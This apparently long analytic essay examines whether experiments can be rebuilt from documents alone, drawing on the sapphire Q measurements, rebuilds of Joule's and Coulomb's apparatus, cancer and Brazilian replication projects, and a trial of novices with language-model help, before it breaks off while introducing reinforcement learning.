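The sapphire measurement falls between these cases. Nobody in the West knew the true Q, so no reading was obviously right, but almost all the likely errors made the reading too low. Energy can leak out through the thread, the clamp, the grease or the remaining gas. An accidentally high reading would require something to feed energy into the crystal at its own frequency, which is unlikely at 40 kHz. A fault in the laser system could also give a misleading reading, though Collins did not think this a strong possibility. One honestly reported high reading was therefore better evidence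 than many low ones, and anyone rebuilding the experiment could treat any rise in measured Q as progress.

The rebuilder still could not tell when to stop, since a Q that settles at 5×10⁷ looks just like the property of a mediocre crystal. The published figure of 4×10⁸ helped even people who couldn't reproduce it, because they knew from it that the suspension might be causing a steady low reading. Few experiments offer this much guidance. When errors can push a result either way, a rebuilder whose number differs from the original has no reason to assume that a higher one is better.

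### Trust and persistence

Accidents could hardly explain the Moscow figures, so Western physicists wondered whether the Russians had special crystals or whether the figures were false. The Russians did nothing to deny having special crystals. They had begun the work for the guidance systems of cruise missiles, and some people supposed that the military had developed the sapphire. As for false figures, anyone could fake a long ringdown by putting the wrong time scale on the chart. One scientist told Collins that the Russian technique involved a lot of "black magic".

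Because of the Cold War, Western physicists had few ways to judge a Russian laboratory. Braginsky himself was well known, and the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne had vouched for him for two decades. But Robert Dicke, a famous American experimentalist, had publicly disputed one of the Moscow group's early results on another subject, and some Americans thought the question was still open.

The Glasgow group came to trust the Russians' measurement within a few days in Moscow because they saw how carefully the Russians worked. They would not see a high reading for another year. In Glasgow, Checkhov correctly predicted when a change would make the reading worse. The group stayed confident even after the episode of the wrong crystal, though Collins thinks a similar episode would have come close to disproving a claim about the paranormal.

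Collins concludes that trust leads to replication as well as replication to trust. A laboratory whose attempts keep failing will continue for longer if it believes the result is real. This seems right, though the Glasgow group had a better reason for its trust than Donald gave when he remarked that "you just know" with some people. Checkhov's correct predictions were evidence that he understood the apparatus. They were weaker evidence that sapphire could reach 4×10⁸, and a skilled experimenter who was wrong about that might have inspired the same trust.

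A group that repeats an experiment without being able to consult the original experimenters has to rely on their records for confidence in the result. Original decay curves would help, since a reader could check the time scale and shape of the decay. Laboratory notebooks would help too. The Glasgow group learned that it had the wrong crystal only because Checkhov could look it up, and if Moscow's notebooks had been lost, the group might have gone on blaming its suspensions.

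### Replications without a visit

Collins reports two results that count against the need for personal contact. In July 1999, a month after the Glasgow success, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently replicated the Russian results with a tungsten wire. An American group had apparently measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method. Collins takes these as examples of how a group can repeat a difficult measurement without learning it from its originator, either by reinventing the old method or by inventing a new one.

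He doesn't name either group. Locke and colleagues worked in Perth, but they got their best room-temperature results with niobium and only 6×10⁷ with tungsten, so theirs may not be the replication he heard about. They do cite the Moscow book for both the grease and the loss formula, which suggests that an experienced laboratory could learn a lot from the text, though the citation doesn't prove that they worked from the text alone.

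Penn, Harry and colleagues (2000), in *High quality factor measured in fused silica*, illustrate the other way, though they may not be the group Collins meant. At Syracuse University, they hung a glass rod from a chain of several bobs, which kept the rod from rubbing against its support, so they did not need to know how Checkhov greased a thread. They measured a Q of 57 million at 726 Hz, for which the formula gives a τ of almost seven hours. A new team may often do better to design around a lost skill than to recover it, provided that it knows what the skill was for. In this case, the purpose was to stop energy escaping through the support.

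### Reporting how hard a result was

Collins recommends that scientists state in their papers how hard a result was to get the first time and how hard it remains. He calls this a second-order measure of skill, because it shows how much skill the work demands without describing the skill itself. In his invented example, a group took 17 months and about 165 runs, each lasting around a day, to get its first result. The group now needs about 7 two-hour runs for a new sample, with a range from 1 to 13, and it prints a diagram of the last ten samples.

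A newcomer can use the first figure to judge how long to persevere, and someone who has succeeded once can use the second to judge whether to expect the next attempt to be easy. Collins says measuring Q is more like golf than like riding a bicycle, because it stays difficult after the first success.

Such figures would help a laboratory interpret a run of failures like Glasgow's with its twenty suspensions. If a competent group succeeds once in 7 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, the probability of twenty failures in a row is (6/7)²⁰, or about 5 percent, so the laboratory should suspect its crystal or its method. If the usual rate is one success in 165, the probability is 89 percent, and twenty failures are almost no evidence of a problem. This calculation is rough because people learn from their attempts, which are therefore not independent, but without any figure the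 laboratory cannot make even a rough estimate.

The proposal would add only a few lines to a paper, but Collins expected resistance because scientists conventionally write as though the work had been effortless, and admitting to 165 runs would look like weakness. He does not discuss the practical difficulty that a group must count its failures as it goes along and decide whether a broken thread or an abandoned set-up counts as a run.

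The idea does not seem to have spread, and no journal appears to require such figures. Willems and Busby come fairly close to providing them in their Caltech report. They plot every sapphire reading and colour the points by suspension, so a reader can see how much the result changes when the same people hang the same crystal again. They also report that their thinnest wire broke under the weight of a glass mass. They wrote for a committee choosing a mirror material, and did not say how many months the work took.

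## Experiments and devices rebuilt from documents after contact was lost

Historians have rebuilt the best-known experiments of James Joule, who died in 1889, and Charles Coulomb, who died in 1806, from what the two men left behind. They could not ask either man for help, whereas physicists who had trouble with the TEA laser could telephone a laboratory that had one, and the Glasgow group could email Moscow about its sapphire. The historians were in roughly the same position as someone reviving a dormant agenda, except that they had the large advantage of knowing what the answer should be.

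### Joule's paddle wheel

Joule wanted to know how much mechanical work it takes to warm water. Falling weights turned paddles in a copper vessel, and he found that the temperature rose in proportion to the work, according to the Science Museum Group's *Mechanical equivalent of heat apparatus*. If weights totalling W fall through a total height h and warm a mass m of water by ΔT, the work needed per unit of heating is

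J = Wh / (m ΔT)

apart from corrections for friction and for the heat that the vessel absorbs. Joule gave detailed measurements in his 1850 paper, which Young (2015), in *Heat, work and subtle fluids*, treats as the culmination of a long series of experiments. The museum also has the original vessel, vane and spindle, so a rebuilder doesn't depend on the text alone for their dimensions.

The hard part is measuring the temperature rise, ΔT. In Joule's 1850 experiments, twenty falls of the weights warmed the water by only about half a degree Fahrenheit, so an error of a twentieth of a degree would change J, the mechanical equivalent of heat, by about ten percent.

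In *Reworking the mechanical value of heat*, Sibum (1995) described building a working copy of Joule's apparatus and running the experiment himself. At first he could not get Joule's figure by following the paper. Winding heavy weights back up twenty times is hard work, and the experimenter's body warmed the room in which he was trying to detect a tiny rise in temperature. He also had to learn to read a thermometer to a very small fraction of a degree, quickly and without disturbing it. Joule had printed his readings but had written little about how to move around the apparatus while taking them.

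Joule came from a brewing family, and brewers depended on careful thermometry. Sibum (1998), in *Les gestes de la mesure*, used this background to argue that historians should stop treating such abilities as purely personal or tacit. He calls them gestural knowledge, meaning skill in the trained movements of the body. He told the Barcelona university magazine UABDivulga (2013) that historians can learn what past experimenters knew in practice by rebuilding equipment and working with it. Historians on the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Experiment, Gestural Knowledge and Scientific Change* project think experimenters acquire this knowledge when something breaks down or fails.

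The rebuild is good evidence that the measurement needs a skill Joule did not describe. It is weaker evidence that Joule learned the skill in the brewery, since Sibum acquired it without being a brewer. Knowing the modern value of J must also have helped Sibum. Unwanted warmth makes J too low and heat lost from the vessel makes it too high, so a rebuilder who didn't know that value could not have told which way to correct the result.

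### Coulomb's three readings

In 1785 Coulomb reported that two bodies with the same kind of electric charge repel each other with a force that falls as the square of the distance. His instrument, the torsion balance, was a light needle hanging from a fine silver wire inside a glass cylinder. One end of the needle carried a small ball of pith, the spongy tissue inside plant stems, and a second pith ball was fixed beside it. When Coulomb charged the balls, they moved apart, twisting the wire until its resistance balanced the repulsion. He could turn a knob at the top to twist the wire further and force the balls closer together.

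The resistance is proportional to the total twist, which is the angle of the knob plus the angle between the balls. Coulomb published only three readings:

| Knob | Separation of the balls | Total twist |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 36° | 36° |
| 126° | 18° | 144° |
| 567° | 8.5° | 575.5° |

Halving the separation roughly quadrupled the force each time. If the force falls as 1/dⁿ, any two readings with separations d₁ and d₂ and total twists T₁ and T₂ give an estimate of n:

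n ≈ ln(T₂/T₁) / ln(d₁/d₂)

Using the exact geometry, Martínez (2006), in *Replication of Coulomb's Torsion Balance Experiment*, calculated that Coulomb's readings give an average n of 1.911.

Coulomb called the experiment easy to repeat, but Martínez knew of no record from the next two centuries with data like Coulomb's. Georg Friedrich Parrot came within a little over 12 percent in 1818 and blamed his apparatus and his lack of skill. Ludwig Friedrich Kämtz got an exponent of 1.2 in 1823 and later admitted that his balance was too small. Buying a balance did not remove the difficulty. The instrument makers Watkins & Hill advised customers to take "the requisite precautions". The Museum of the History of Science, Oxford notes that they did not explain what these were.

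### Heering's balance and Martínez's balance

Peter Heering, at the University of Oldenburg, built a balance whose dimensions were all within 10 percent of Coulomb's. According to Martínez, Heering worked on it daily for six months before he could take meaningful measurements. The movable ball then behaved in ways Coulomb had never mentioned. It swung out to about 95 degrees, came back, stuck to the fixed ball for half a minute and then moved away, but it still wandered by two or three degrees. In one series of twelve readings, the average exponent was 1.279.

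Heering traced the wandering mainly to electric charge on his own body. When he surrounded the balance with a Faraday cage, a metal mesh that screens out electric fields, he got exponents of 1.728 and 1.635 in two series, much closer to the inverse-square law's 2. But Coulomb had not described a cage, and Heering concluded that Coulomb probably had not obtained his published numbers by measurement. Several historians accepted this conclusion. *Charles Augustin Coulomb and the fundamental law of electrostatics* (2004) also denies that Coulomb gave reliable measurements of how the force varies with distance.

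Martínez worked on his own balance for about four months at the California Institute of Technology in 2005, using glass cylinders left over from an earlier attempt by students. He got his best series with a set-up that differed from Heering's in several ways.

| | Coulomb | Heering | Martínez, final series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | Silver, about 0.035 mm, clamped | Copper, soldered | Silver, about 0.051 mm, clamped |
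| Needle | Waxed silk or reed, ending in gum-lac | PVC | Plastic |
| Readings in a run | 3 | 6, 12 and 21 in three published series | 3 or 4 |
| Metal cage | None mentioned | Needed for the best results | None |

Martínez spent much of his time getting hold of materials that any Paris supplier would have known in 1785. Coulomb gave the weight of a one-foot length of his silver wire but not its diameter, so Martínez worked out the diameter from the density of silver. He then spent months looking for a supplier, and one manufacturer told him it would be nearly impossible to make silver wire so thin in useful lengths. The first "pith balls" he ordered turned out to be foam. When he found real pith, it came in plugs, and he spent two days filing a pair into spheres and smoothing them with his fingernail.

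On 22 August Martínez assembled the version closest to Coulomb's description, with a new waxed needle. The results were the worst of the summer, with exponents close to 1. He moved the fixed ball around and saw that the needle itself was drawn towards it. Coulomb had told readers to end the needle with about four centimetres of gum-lac, a resin that insulates well, but Martínez had none. He went back to an old needle he had drawn from the melted handle of a razor. That night the balls settled at 36 degrees, then at 19.5 with the knob at 126, then at 8.5 with the knob at 567.

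Martínez counts this as agreement with five of Coulomb's six numbers, which is too generous. Three of the six are knob settings that he chose to match Coulomb's after the first separation happened to come out at 36. Only the last two separations could test Coulomb's result, and one of them agreed. The run's average exponent of 1.956 is also the mean of two quite different values, 2.263 and 1.650, as he acknowledges.

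The whole series is better evidence. Over four days Martínez made eighteen runs with the plastic needle, bare pith balls and silver wire, and he reports all of them. The exponent averaged 2.055, and individual runs ranged from 1.68 to 2.71. Most of the high values came after he had twisted a wire too far and weakened it, and the eleven runs without that problem averaged 1.948. One run was as steady as Coulomb's. Martínez had a physical reason to discard the waxed needle, because he had seen it malfunction, though a sceptic could object that he kept changing parts until the exponent came out near 2.

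It is still unclear why Heering needed a cage and Martínez did not. Martínez could lean to within 10 centimetres of the glass without disturbing the needle, and a cage made little difference when he tried one. He suggests that Heering's glass may have insulated less well, that soldering may have damaged the wire, or that the pith was rougher. Heering's long runs also gave charge more time to leak away, which lowers the exponent, but Heering had checked and found the leakage too small to explain his uncaged results. Nobody seems to have swapped the parts one at a time between the two designs. Neither man used Coulomb's needle, so Martínez's claim to have succeeded without altering the materials is not quite right.

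### A sentence nobody can ask Coulomb about

Part of the disagreement is about how to read one sentence in the memoir. Coulomb wrote that with such a thin wire one cannot "répondre de la position naturelle de l'aiguille" (the needle's natural position) except to within two or three degrees. Heering took this as a description of the same wandering he had seen. Martínez translates *répondre* as "match" and thinks Coulomb meant that a wire does not return exactly to zero after a hard twist, an effect Coulomb had studied the year before. *Répondre de* ordinarily means "to vouch for", which fits either explanation.

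Shech and Hatleback (2014), in *The Material Intricacies of Coulomb's 1785 Electric Torsion Balance Experiment*, describe a third rebuild, which they consider more faithful than the earlier ones. They used glass pieces identical to Martínez's and discussed the work with him and Heering. They conclude that nobody has yet obtained the same results as Coulomb and that small changes in the set-up quickly ruin the experiment. They also conclude that Coulomb's published figures were probably atypical, whereas Martínez had called them "almost certainly typical".

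The two positions are compatible on the main point, since Coulomb may have measured many times and printed his neatest run. Independent evidence also suggests that he could use the balance well. In 1811 Siméon Denis Poisson calculated how charge spreads over conductors, and his results differed by less than 3.3 percent from measurements Coulomb had made with a torsion balance. Coulomb lacked the mathematics to calculate those values beforehand. The memoir was therefore good enough for a determined physicist to recover something close to the inverse-square law in a few months, but probably not to match Coulomb's precision.

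### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, disputes the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the knowledge is in print. Designers at American weapons laboratories told them in interviews that their work depended on judgement that a newcomer acquires over years beside experienced colleagues. If all design and testing stopped for long enough, the people with this judgement would retire and die. The documents would survive, but a later generation would have to reinvent much of the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that the loss would be permanent.

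Their historical evidence is how long successive countries took to build their first atomic bomb. If the essential knowledge were explicit, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first. The American project took about three years, from 1942 to the test of July 1945. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its full-scale effort in 1945, despite having detailed reports from spies. Britain took more than five years from its decision of January 1947, although some of its leading scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. China started in 1955 and took more than nine years.

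These times fit the argument but do not establish it. The Americans spent far more than their successors could, and a programme may wait years for materials and factories even when its designers are ready. Deciding when each programme began is also partly a matter of judgement. The later countries also lacked the full American record, so their slowness reflects secrecy as well as missing skill, and we cannot tell from it how far complete documents would have taken them.

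In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore in California, one of the two American centres of weapons design, began the Nth Country Experiment, which asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from open literature. They had recent doctorates, no experience of weapons work and no access to classified information. Two people worked on it at a time, with one replacement, and the project ended in 1967 after about three person-years of work. Reviewers at the laboratory judged the design credible.

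This counts against any claim that newcomers must learn design from a master. However, the physicists could describe a test they wanted to run, and laboratory staff would tell them what the result would have been. Rebuilders whose originators are gone would have to obtain such results themselves. The physicists also produced only a paper design, which nobody built. Much of the practical skill lies in the materials, manufacture and testing that a working device needs. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument covers the whole capability, from design to working device, so the experiment weakens it without refuting it.

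### Is tacit knowledge just knowledge nobody paid to write down?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that scholars used the word "tacit" far too freely. They held that people write knowledge down when the benefit exceeds the cost, and that most knowledge called tacit is unwritten because recording it isn't worth the cost. A group may also have absorbed its manual so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more, leading a visitor to conclude wrongly that none exists. The economists called this a displaced codebook. They accepted that some knowledge may be impossible to articulate but thought it mattered little for their subject.

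Collins's objection, which he had already set out in *Changing Order*, concerns what it takes to follow any instruction. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way will probably say 10, but continuing with 82, 822, 8222 also adds a 2 each time, in a sense. A further rule could exclude this, but the reader would have to interpret that rule too. At some point she must simply know how to go on, and Collins thinks people learn this by growing up in a community. Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall, in *Why All This Fuss About Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002), made the more practical objection that a written account rarely captures everything a skilled person does.

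The economists' view implies that a rebuilder with unlimited text would fail only because a sentence was missing or because of the cost of finding and using the right one. Collins's view implies that some failures would remain however much text she had, and that their number would depend on what she could do before she began to read. Cowan and his colleagues accept that readers need some training, but they and Collins disagree about whether text could in principle supply it.

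Martínez's trouble with the needle began when he could not follow the memoir's instruction about gum-lac. He had read the instruction but did not know how much depended on it until the experiment failed, so his case supports the economists less than it first appears to. His appendix now explains how much the gum-lac matters, and also records his failed runs and how he shaped the pith. Shech and Hatleback therefore started with far more text than he had, and with his advice, but they still did not match Coulomb's figures. Their result would support Collins if Coulomb's figures were normal for the apparatus. If Coulomb published a lucky run, neither skill nor more text would reliably reproduce it.

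Sibum's experience doesn't fully support either side. He could have learned about the problem of body heat from a single sentence, but he had to practise to become quick with a thermometer. He did this without a teacher, on an apparatus whose correct result he already knew.

Sibum, Heering, Martínez and the Livermore physicists also belonged to a living scientific culture, in which other people had taught them to handle instruments, estimate errors and read a physics paper. Only the particular experiment or device was new to them. Their successes therefore do not contradict Collins, who expects competent readers to accomplish a good deal from documents. Testing his claim properly would require readers from outside the discipline, and none of these cases had any.

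## Replicating cancer biology from published methods

Historians rebuilt Joule's paddle wheel and Coulomb's balance because the experiments were famous, so these cases can't show how often an ordinary published method is good enough to work from. To estimate that, someone has to choose many papers by a fixed rule and try to replicate them all. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology did this between 2013 and 2020. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, ran it with Science Exchange, an online marketplace where researchers hire laboratories.

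The team took 53 of the most cited and most read papers of 2010 to 2012 in preclinical cancer biology, the research on cells and animals that comes before trials in people. It picked 193 experiments from these papers, mostly ones that supported a paper's main conclusions. It then set out to write a full protocol and analysis plan for each paper, and submitted plans for 32 papers to the journal *eLife*. *eLife* sent the plans to reviewers before any laboratory work began, and always invited at least one original author to take part. Journals call this kind of plan a Registered Report and judge the finished study by whether the experimenters followed the plan, whatever the result.

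The project's results show separately whether a competent laboratory could attempt an experiment from the paper and whether the finding held when a laboratory did. The first matters more for reconstruction, because a laboratory can't test a finding until it can run the experiment.

### From 193 experiments to 50

Errington, Denis and colleagues, in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, counted how many experiments survived each stage.

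| Stage | Experiments | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 193 | 53 |
| Protocol submitted for review | 97 | 32 |
| Protocol accepted and published | 87 | 29 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 | 29 |
| Completed | 50 | 23 |

Half the experiments dropped out before a reviewer saw a protocol, and one early difficulty was missing data. A replicator needs to know the size of the original effect and how much the measurements varied to decide how many mice or samples to use. The team found at least some of the original data in public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. When it asked, authors sent raw data for another 31 and summary figures for 27, but it got nothing for the remaining 131. For 53 experiments, the paper showed only a representative image or graph. The team read the heights of bars and error bars off the printed figures where it could.

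The methods sections were also too incomplete for the team to write a full protocol for any of the 193 experiments without asking the authors questions. The team rated 17 experiments as needing few clarifications, 77 some, 60 moderate, and 39 strong or extreme. The description of one experiment in the "few" group lacked catalogue numbers, the cell density at one step and some instrument settings. The description of one in the "extreme" group left out how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, on which days they took measurements and how they calculated the reported ratios.

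The zero is therefore less serious than it seems, because a skilled laboratory could guess a catalogue number and would probably be right. The team itself guessed in some cases. One paper on a drug in mice with prostate tumours gave the strain and sex of the mice and the number of cells, but not how to grow the tumours, so the replicating laboratory used its own standard approach. A group that could not ask the original authors would have to guess at every gap, without knowing which guesses mattered.

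Authors differed greatly in how much they helped. The team rated them extremely or very helpful for 79 experiments (41 percent), moderately or somewhat helpful for 36, and minimally helpful for 17. For the other 61 (32 percent), they gave no help or never replied. One author answered a question about a specific step with "a standard procedure was used". A more helpful corresponding author tracked down former colleagues at other institutions and volunteered extra details. Another group told the team which of several mouse strains it had used, and shared a test that it had left out of the paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

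Authors who received longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.20 across experiments), so workload explains little of the difference in helpfulness. Although the papers were at most three years old when the project began, the original authors were effectively unavailable for about a third of the experiments.

Many experiments also depended on materials that no company or repository supplied, such as a particular cell line, antibody, mouse or plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into cells). The team asked for such materials for 136 experiments, and the original authors agreed to share them for 94. One group promised a plasmid, but after more than a year the institutions had still not settled the legal agreement, so the team remade it and deposited it where others could order it. Machine-learning papers seldom require physical materials, though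 unreleased trained weights can hold up a rebuilder in the same way.

### Changes after the work had started

Of the 76 experiments that laboratories started, 25 went ahead as planned and 51 needed changes to the protocol. The laboratories made all the necessary changes in 21 of those 51 and none in 12. In one experiment the mice developed tumours, but the cells, which were engineered to glow, were too dim for the camera to detect. The laboratory selected the brightest cells, ran a pilot study to find a new timetable and completed the work. Another laboratory had to get a gene working in at least 80 percent of its brain-tumour cells before it could begin. It tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80 percent, so it gave up without testing the finding.

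Specialists had read these protocols and judged them complete, sometimes with the original authors' help, but two-thirds did not work as written. This is stronger evidence about the limits of text than the missing catalogue numbers. Errington and colleagues point out that the protocols may not have been the cause. A laboratory may have made a mistake that nobody noticed, or the cells may never have behaved as the original paper reported.

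*Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers the 11 papers for which the team published a plan but did not finish the work. Laboratories stopped work on four without any result, got incomplete results for two, and completed some of the planned experiments for five. Some of the obstacles were ordinary technical problems.

Money and time also limited how many experiments the team completed. A replication took 197 weeks on average from choosing the paper to acceptance of the results, including 90 weeks in the laboratory, and each experiment cost about $53,000. As costs rose, the team dropped some workable experiments to pay for others that were further along. The completion rate of 26 percent therefore partly reflects one project's budget, and a team focused on a single experiment might have got further with it.

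### Whether the findings held

The 50 completed experiments contained 158 separate effects, such as whether a drug shrank tumours and whether it lengthened survival. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, compared each with the original. They put the effects on a common scale, the standardized mean difference:

d = (mean of treated group − mean of control group) / standard deviation

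For the positive effects that papers had reported numerically, the median d was 2.96 in the originals and 0.43 in the replications, 85 percent lower. If measurements in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen treated sample exceeds a randomly chosen control with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is about 98 percent for the original median and 62 percent for the replication median.

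Researchers do not agree on one test of whether a replication has succeeded, so the team used several. Five of them could be applied to 97 positive effects:

| Test | Effects that passed |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant in the same direction | 42 (43%) |
| Original effect within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 17 (18%) |
| Replication effect within the original's 95% confidence interval | 42 (43%) |
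| Replication effect within the original's 95% prediction interval | 56 (58%) |
| Significant when original and replication data are combined | 60 (62%) |

The prediction interval is the range in which the result of a second experiment should fall if both experiments measure the same thing. This test is easier to pass when the original result is imprecise, because the interval is then so wide that almost any second result will fit. The team would have expected about 87 percent to pass the first test if the originals had been accurate. Overall, 39 of the 97 positive effects (40 percent) passed at least three of the five tests, as did 12 of the 15 effects for which the original paper had reported no difference, giving a combined rate of 46 percent.

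The uncompleted experiments were not failures of the finding, and nobody knows whether they would have done better or worse than the rest. Multiplying 26 percent by 46 percent therefore does not show that about one finding in eight is sound. In the replications, 79 percent of all positive effects went in the original direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, and larger original effects tended to stay larger.

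### The objection that replicators lacked skill

*From the Catastrophic Objective Irreproducibility of Cancer Research and Unavoidable Failures*, an article on cancer therapies, reports that some of the original authors criticised the project's assessment of their work. One obvious defence is that the replicators did not know how to do the experiment. Errington and colleagues imagine a sceptic making this argument, who says the original authors are essential because of their particular skills or tacit knowledge. Critics had made much the same argument against an earlier replication project in psychology.

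The team replies that it hired laboratories with the right instruments and expertise, used the original materials where it could get them, and had experts review every protocol. It also cites a psychology follow-up in which researchers repeated disputed replications with protocols that specialists and original authors had revised, and the findings replicated no better than before. In the team's own data, experiments did not succeed more consistently when the original authors had shared materials or answered questions well.

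The psychology evidence is hard to apply to cancer biology, since most psychology experiments need little of the manual skill that a tumour graft does. The comparison within the cancer project is more relevant, but it covers only completed experiments, so it may leave out laboratories that needed help, didn't get it and never finished. It also measures help that authors gave from a distance, whereas the Glasgow physicists matched the Moscow figures only after Checkhov had worked beside them again.

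The direction of the errors doesn't settle the dispute either, because clumsy replications and exaggerated original results would produce the same pattern. Clumsy work usually blurs the difference between treated and untreated groups, so unskilled replicators would tend to find smaller effects and would easily "replicate" a finding of no difference. Exaggeration in the original results is likely because journals prefer striking results from small samples, and the median original sample size was eight. Errington and colleagues accept that they can't rule out mistakes in any given replication.

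Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, had already asked what it means to repeat a methodology when no two experiments are identical. The project's working answer was that a replication may differ from the original in any way that experts believe is irrelevant, and that the experts should say so in advance. In one replication, of a study on drugs for a bone cancer called Ewing's sarcoma, the team proposed using some cell lines that the original had not used, and the reviewers raised no concern. After the replication failed to find a significant effect, the reviewers suggested that the cell lines might be the reason. They may have been right, but nobody had called the difference important beforehand.

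### Brazilian laboratories that worked without the authors

The cancer project asked the original authors about every experiment, so it can't show what happens when replicators have no contact with them. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative comes closer. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, first released in April 2025, describes the initiative's attempt to have three laboratories repeat each of 60 experiments from Brazilian articles. Each experiment used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that measures anxiety in rodents.

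The coordinators copied each published method into a protocol and left blanks where the article gave no detail. The laboratories filled the blanks from their own experience, without knowing which article the experiment came from or what its result had been. Reviewers who had read the article checked their choices. The coordinators also asked the original authors for missing information, but they saved the answers for later analysis and did not use them in the protocols.

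The Initiative carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications, or 79 percent. This completion rate was much higher than the cancer project's, but the Initiative had chosen cheap experiments that needed only commercially available materials, so the difference doesn't show that contacting authors is useless. It does suggest that a competent laboratory can usually attempt an experiment without asking anyone when the method is common and the supplies are on sale.

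Getting the same result was harder. A committee that didn't know the results excluded 53 replications for reasons such as departures from the protocol or too few samples, leaving 90 replications of 45 experiments. When the coordinators pooled the replications of each experiment, 9 of the 45 (20 percent) gave a significant effect in the original direction. On the most favourable test, 17 of 39 (44 percent) succeeded. The median difference between the two groups in an experiment fell from 80 percent in the original articles to 8 percent in the replications. These figures include corrections the coordinators made to 26 replications after finding errors they had missed in their first checks.

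The Brazilian project's rate of significant results is less than half the cancer project's 43 percent. The projects differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the lack of contact with authors. The Brazilian coordinators took a random sample of articles and the first significant result in each, while the cancer team took famous papers and their central claims. Many of the Brazilian replications also had too little statistical power, because measurements varied more than the coordinators had expected.

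Using three laboratories helped show where the disagreement came from. Replications of the same experiment differed from the original more than they differed from each other, by a median factor of 1.21, so some of the disagreement must come from the original articles. But laboratories that followed the same protocol also disagreed considerably with each other.

The coordinators recorded departures from the protocol in 95 percent of replications. The most common reason was that the cells or animals did not behave as expected, and many laboratories said they could have foreseen the problem only through direct experience with them. The Initiative calls its approach "one-shot" because each laboratory had to settle its method beforehand and had little room to adjust it. A group reviving an old line of work would keep adjusting for months and might succeed where these laboratories failed, but it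 would also be tempted to stop as soon as it got the expected number.

### Two laboratories that shook tissue differently

Sometimes experimenters do find the detail that explains why their results differ. In 2014 William Hines and his colleagues described a collaboration on human breast cells between Mina Bissell's laboratory on the West Coast of the United States and Kornelia Polyak's on the East Coast. Both groups used flow cytometry, in which a machine passes labelled cells through a laser beam one at a time and sorts them by the light they give off. Their methods, reagents and tissue seemed identical, but they consistently got different profiles of the cells.

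The two laboratories found the cause when their members did the work side by side. Before sorting, both groups used enzymes to free the cells from the tissue, and one group agitated the mixture much more vigorously than the other. Both ways of mixing were common, so neither group had thought to mention its own. Collins calls this mismatched salience.

Once the researchers knew about the mixing, they could describe it in a single sentence. They then proposed a list of details that every paper using the technique should report. But the two groups were already collaborating when they failed to find the difference, and they had every reason to be open with each other, so even willing correspondents can miss a detail that is obvious at the bench. One case can't show how often this happens, and people publish such stories when they end in a discovery. Someone working only from one group's papers,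 with nobody to work beside, would have had to suspect the mixing and vary it deliberately.

### Beginners with the internet and language models

The replicators described so far were all trained scientists. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that model how biologists produce a virus. They received safety training but no technical instruction or protocols, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use both the internet and the leading language models of the time.

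Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). So few successes provide little evidence about whether the models helped. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would succeed with the models and 12 percent without them.

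The partial results slightly favour the models. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval again included the possibility of no benefit.

Participants could learn some laboratory work from text, despite the low completion rate. The researchers had expected cell culture, which means keeping living cells growing without contamination, to be difficult because students usually learn it from a mentor. But 55 percent of the internet group and 69 percent of the group with language models succeeded at it without one. The models were least useful in a task that depended on choosing exactly the right materials, where they often gave wrong answers. Participants who failed for that reason lacked correct information that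 someone could have written down.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to convey by demonstration than in text. A video can preserve part of what Collins calls ostensive knowledge after the person who made it has gone. But viewers get no feedback on their mistakes, and few research groups film their work.

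The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so the comparison between the two groups may not hold for newer models. The internet group's results don't have that problem, but they concern routine skills that thousands of people have explained online. A new method known to one laboratory would have no such explanations. The trial also had no group with a teacher. If a third group could have questioned an experienced technician for an hour a week, the researchers could have measured how much of the beginners' failure came from lack of contact with an expert and how much from eight weeks being too short.

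## Controlled tests of undocumented details in machine learning

Machine learning researchers can often test whether an undocumented detail matters by changing one line of code and training the model again, whereas a biologist may need new cells or animals and several months. In these tests, called ablations, researchers remove or change one component at a time and measure the effect. Some of the most thorough ablations concern reinforcement learning, where choices that papers barely mentioned affected results as much as the published ideas did.

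### Reinforcement learning and PPO

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agents in the early experiments were small neural networks, not language models. At each step t, the agent observes a state s_t, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, takes an action a_t, and receives a reward, a number that might depend on how far the robot moved forward. The agent's policy, π_θ(a_t | s_t), is the probability that it takes action a_t in state s_t. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to increase the total reward.

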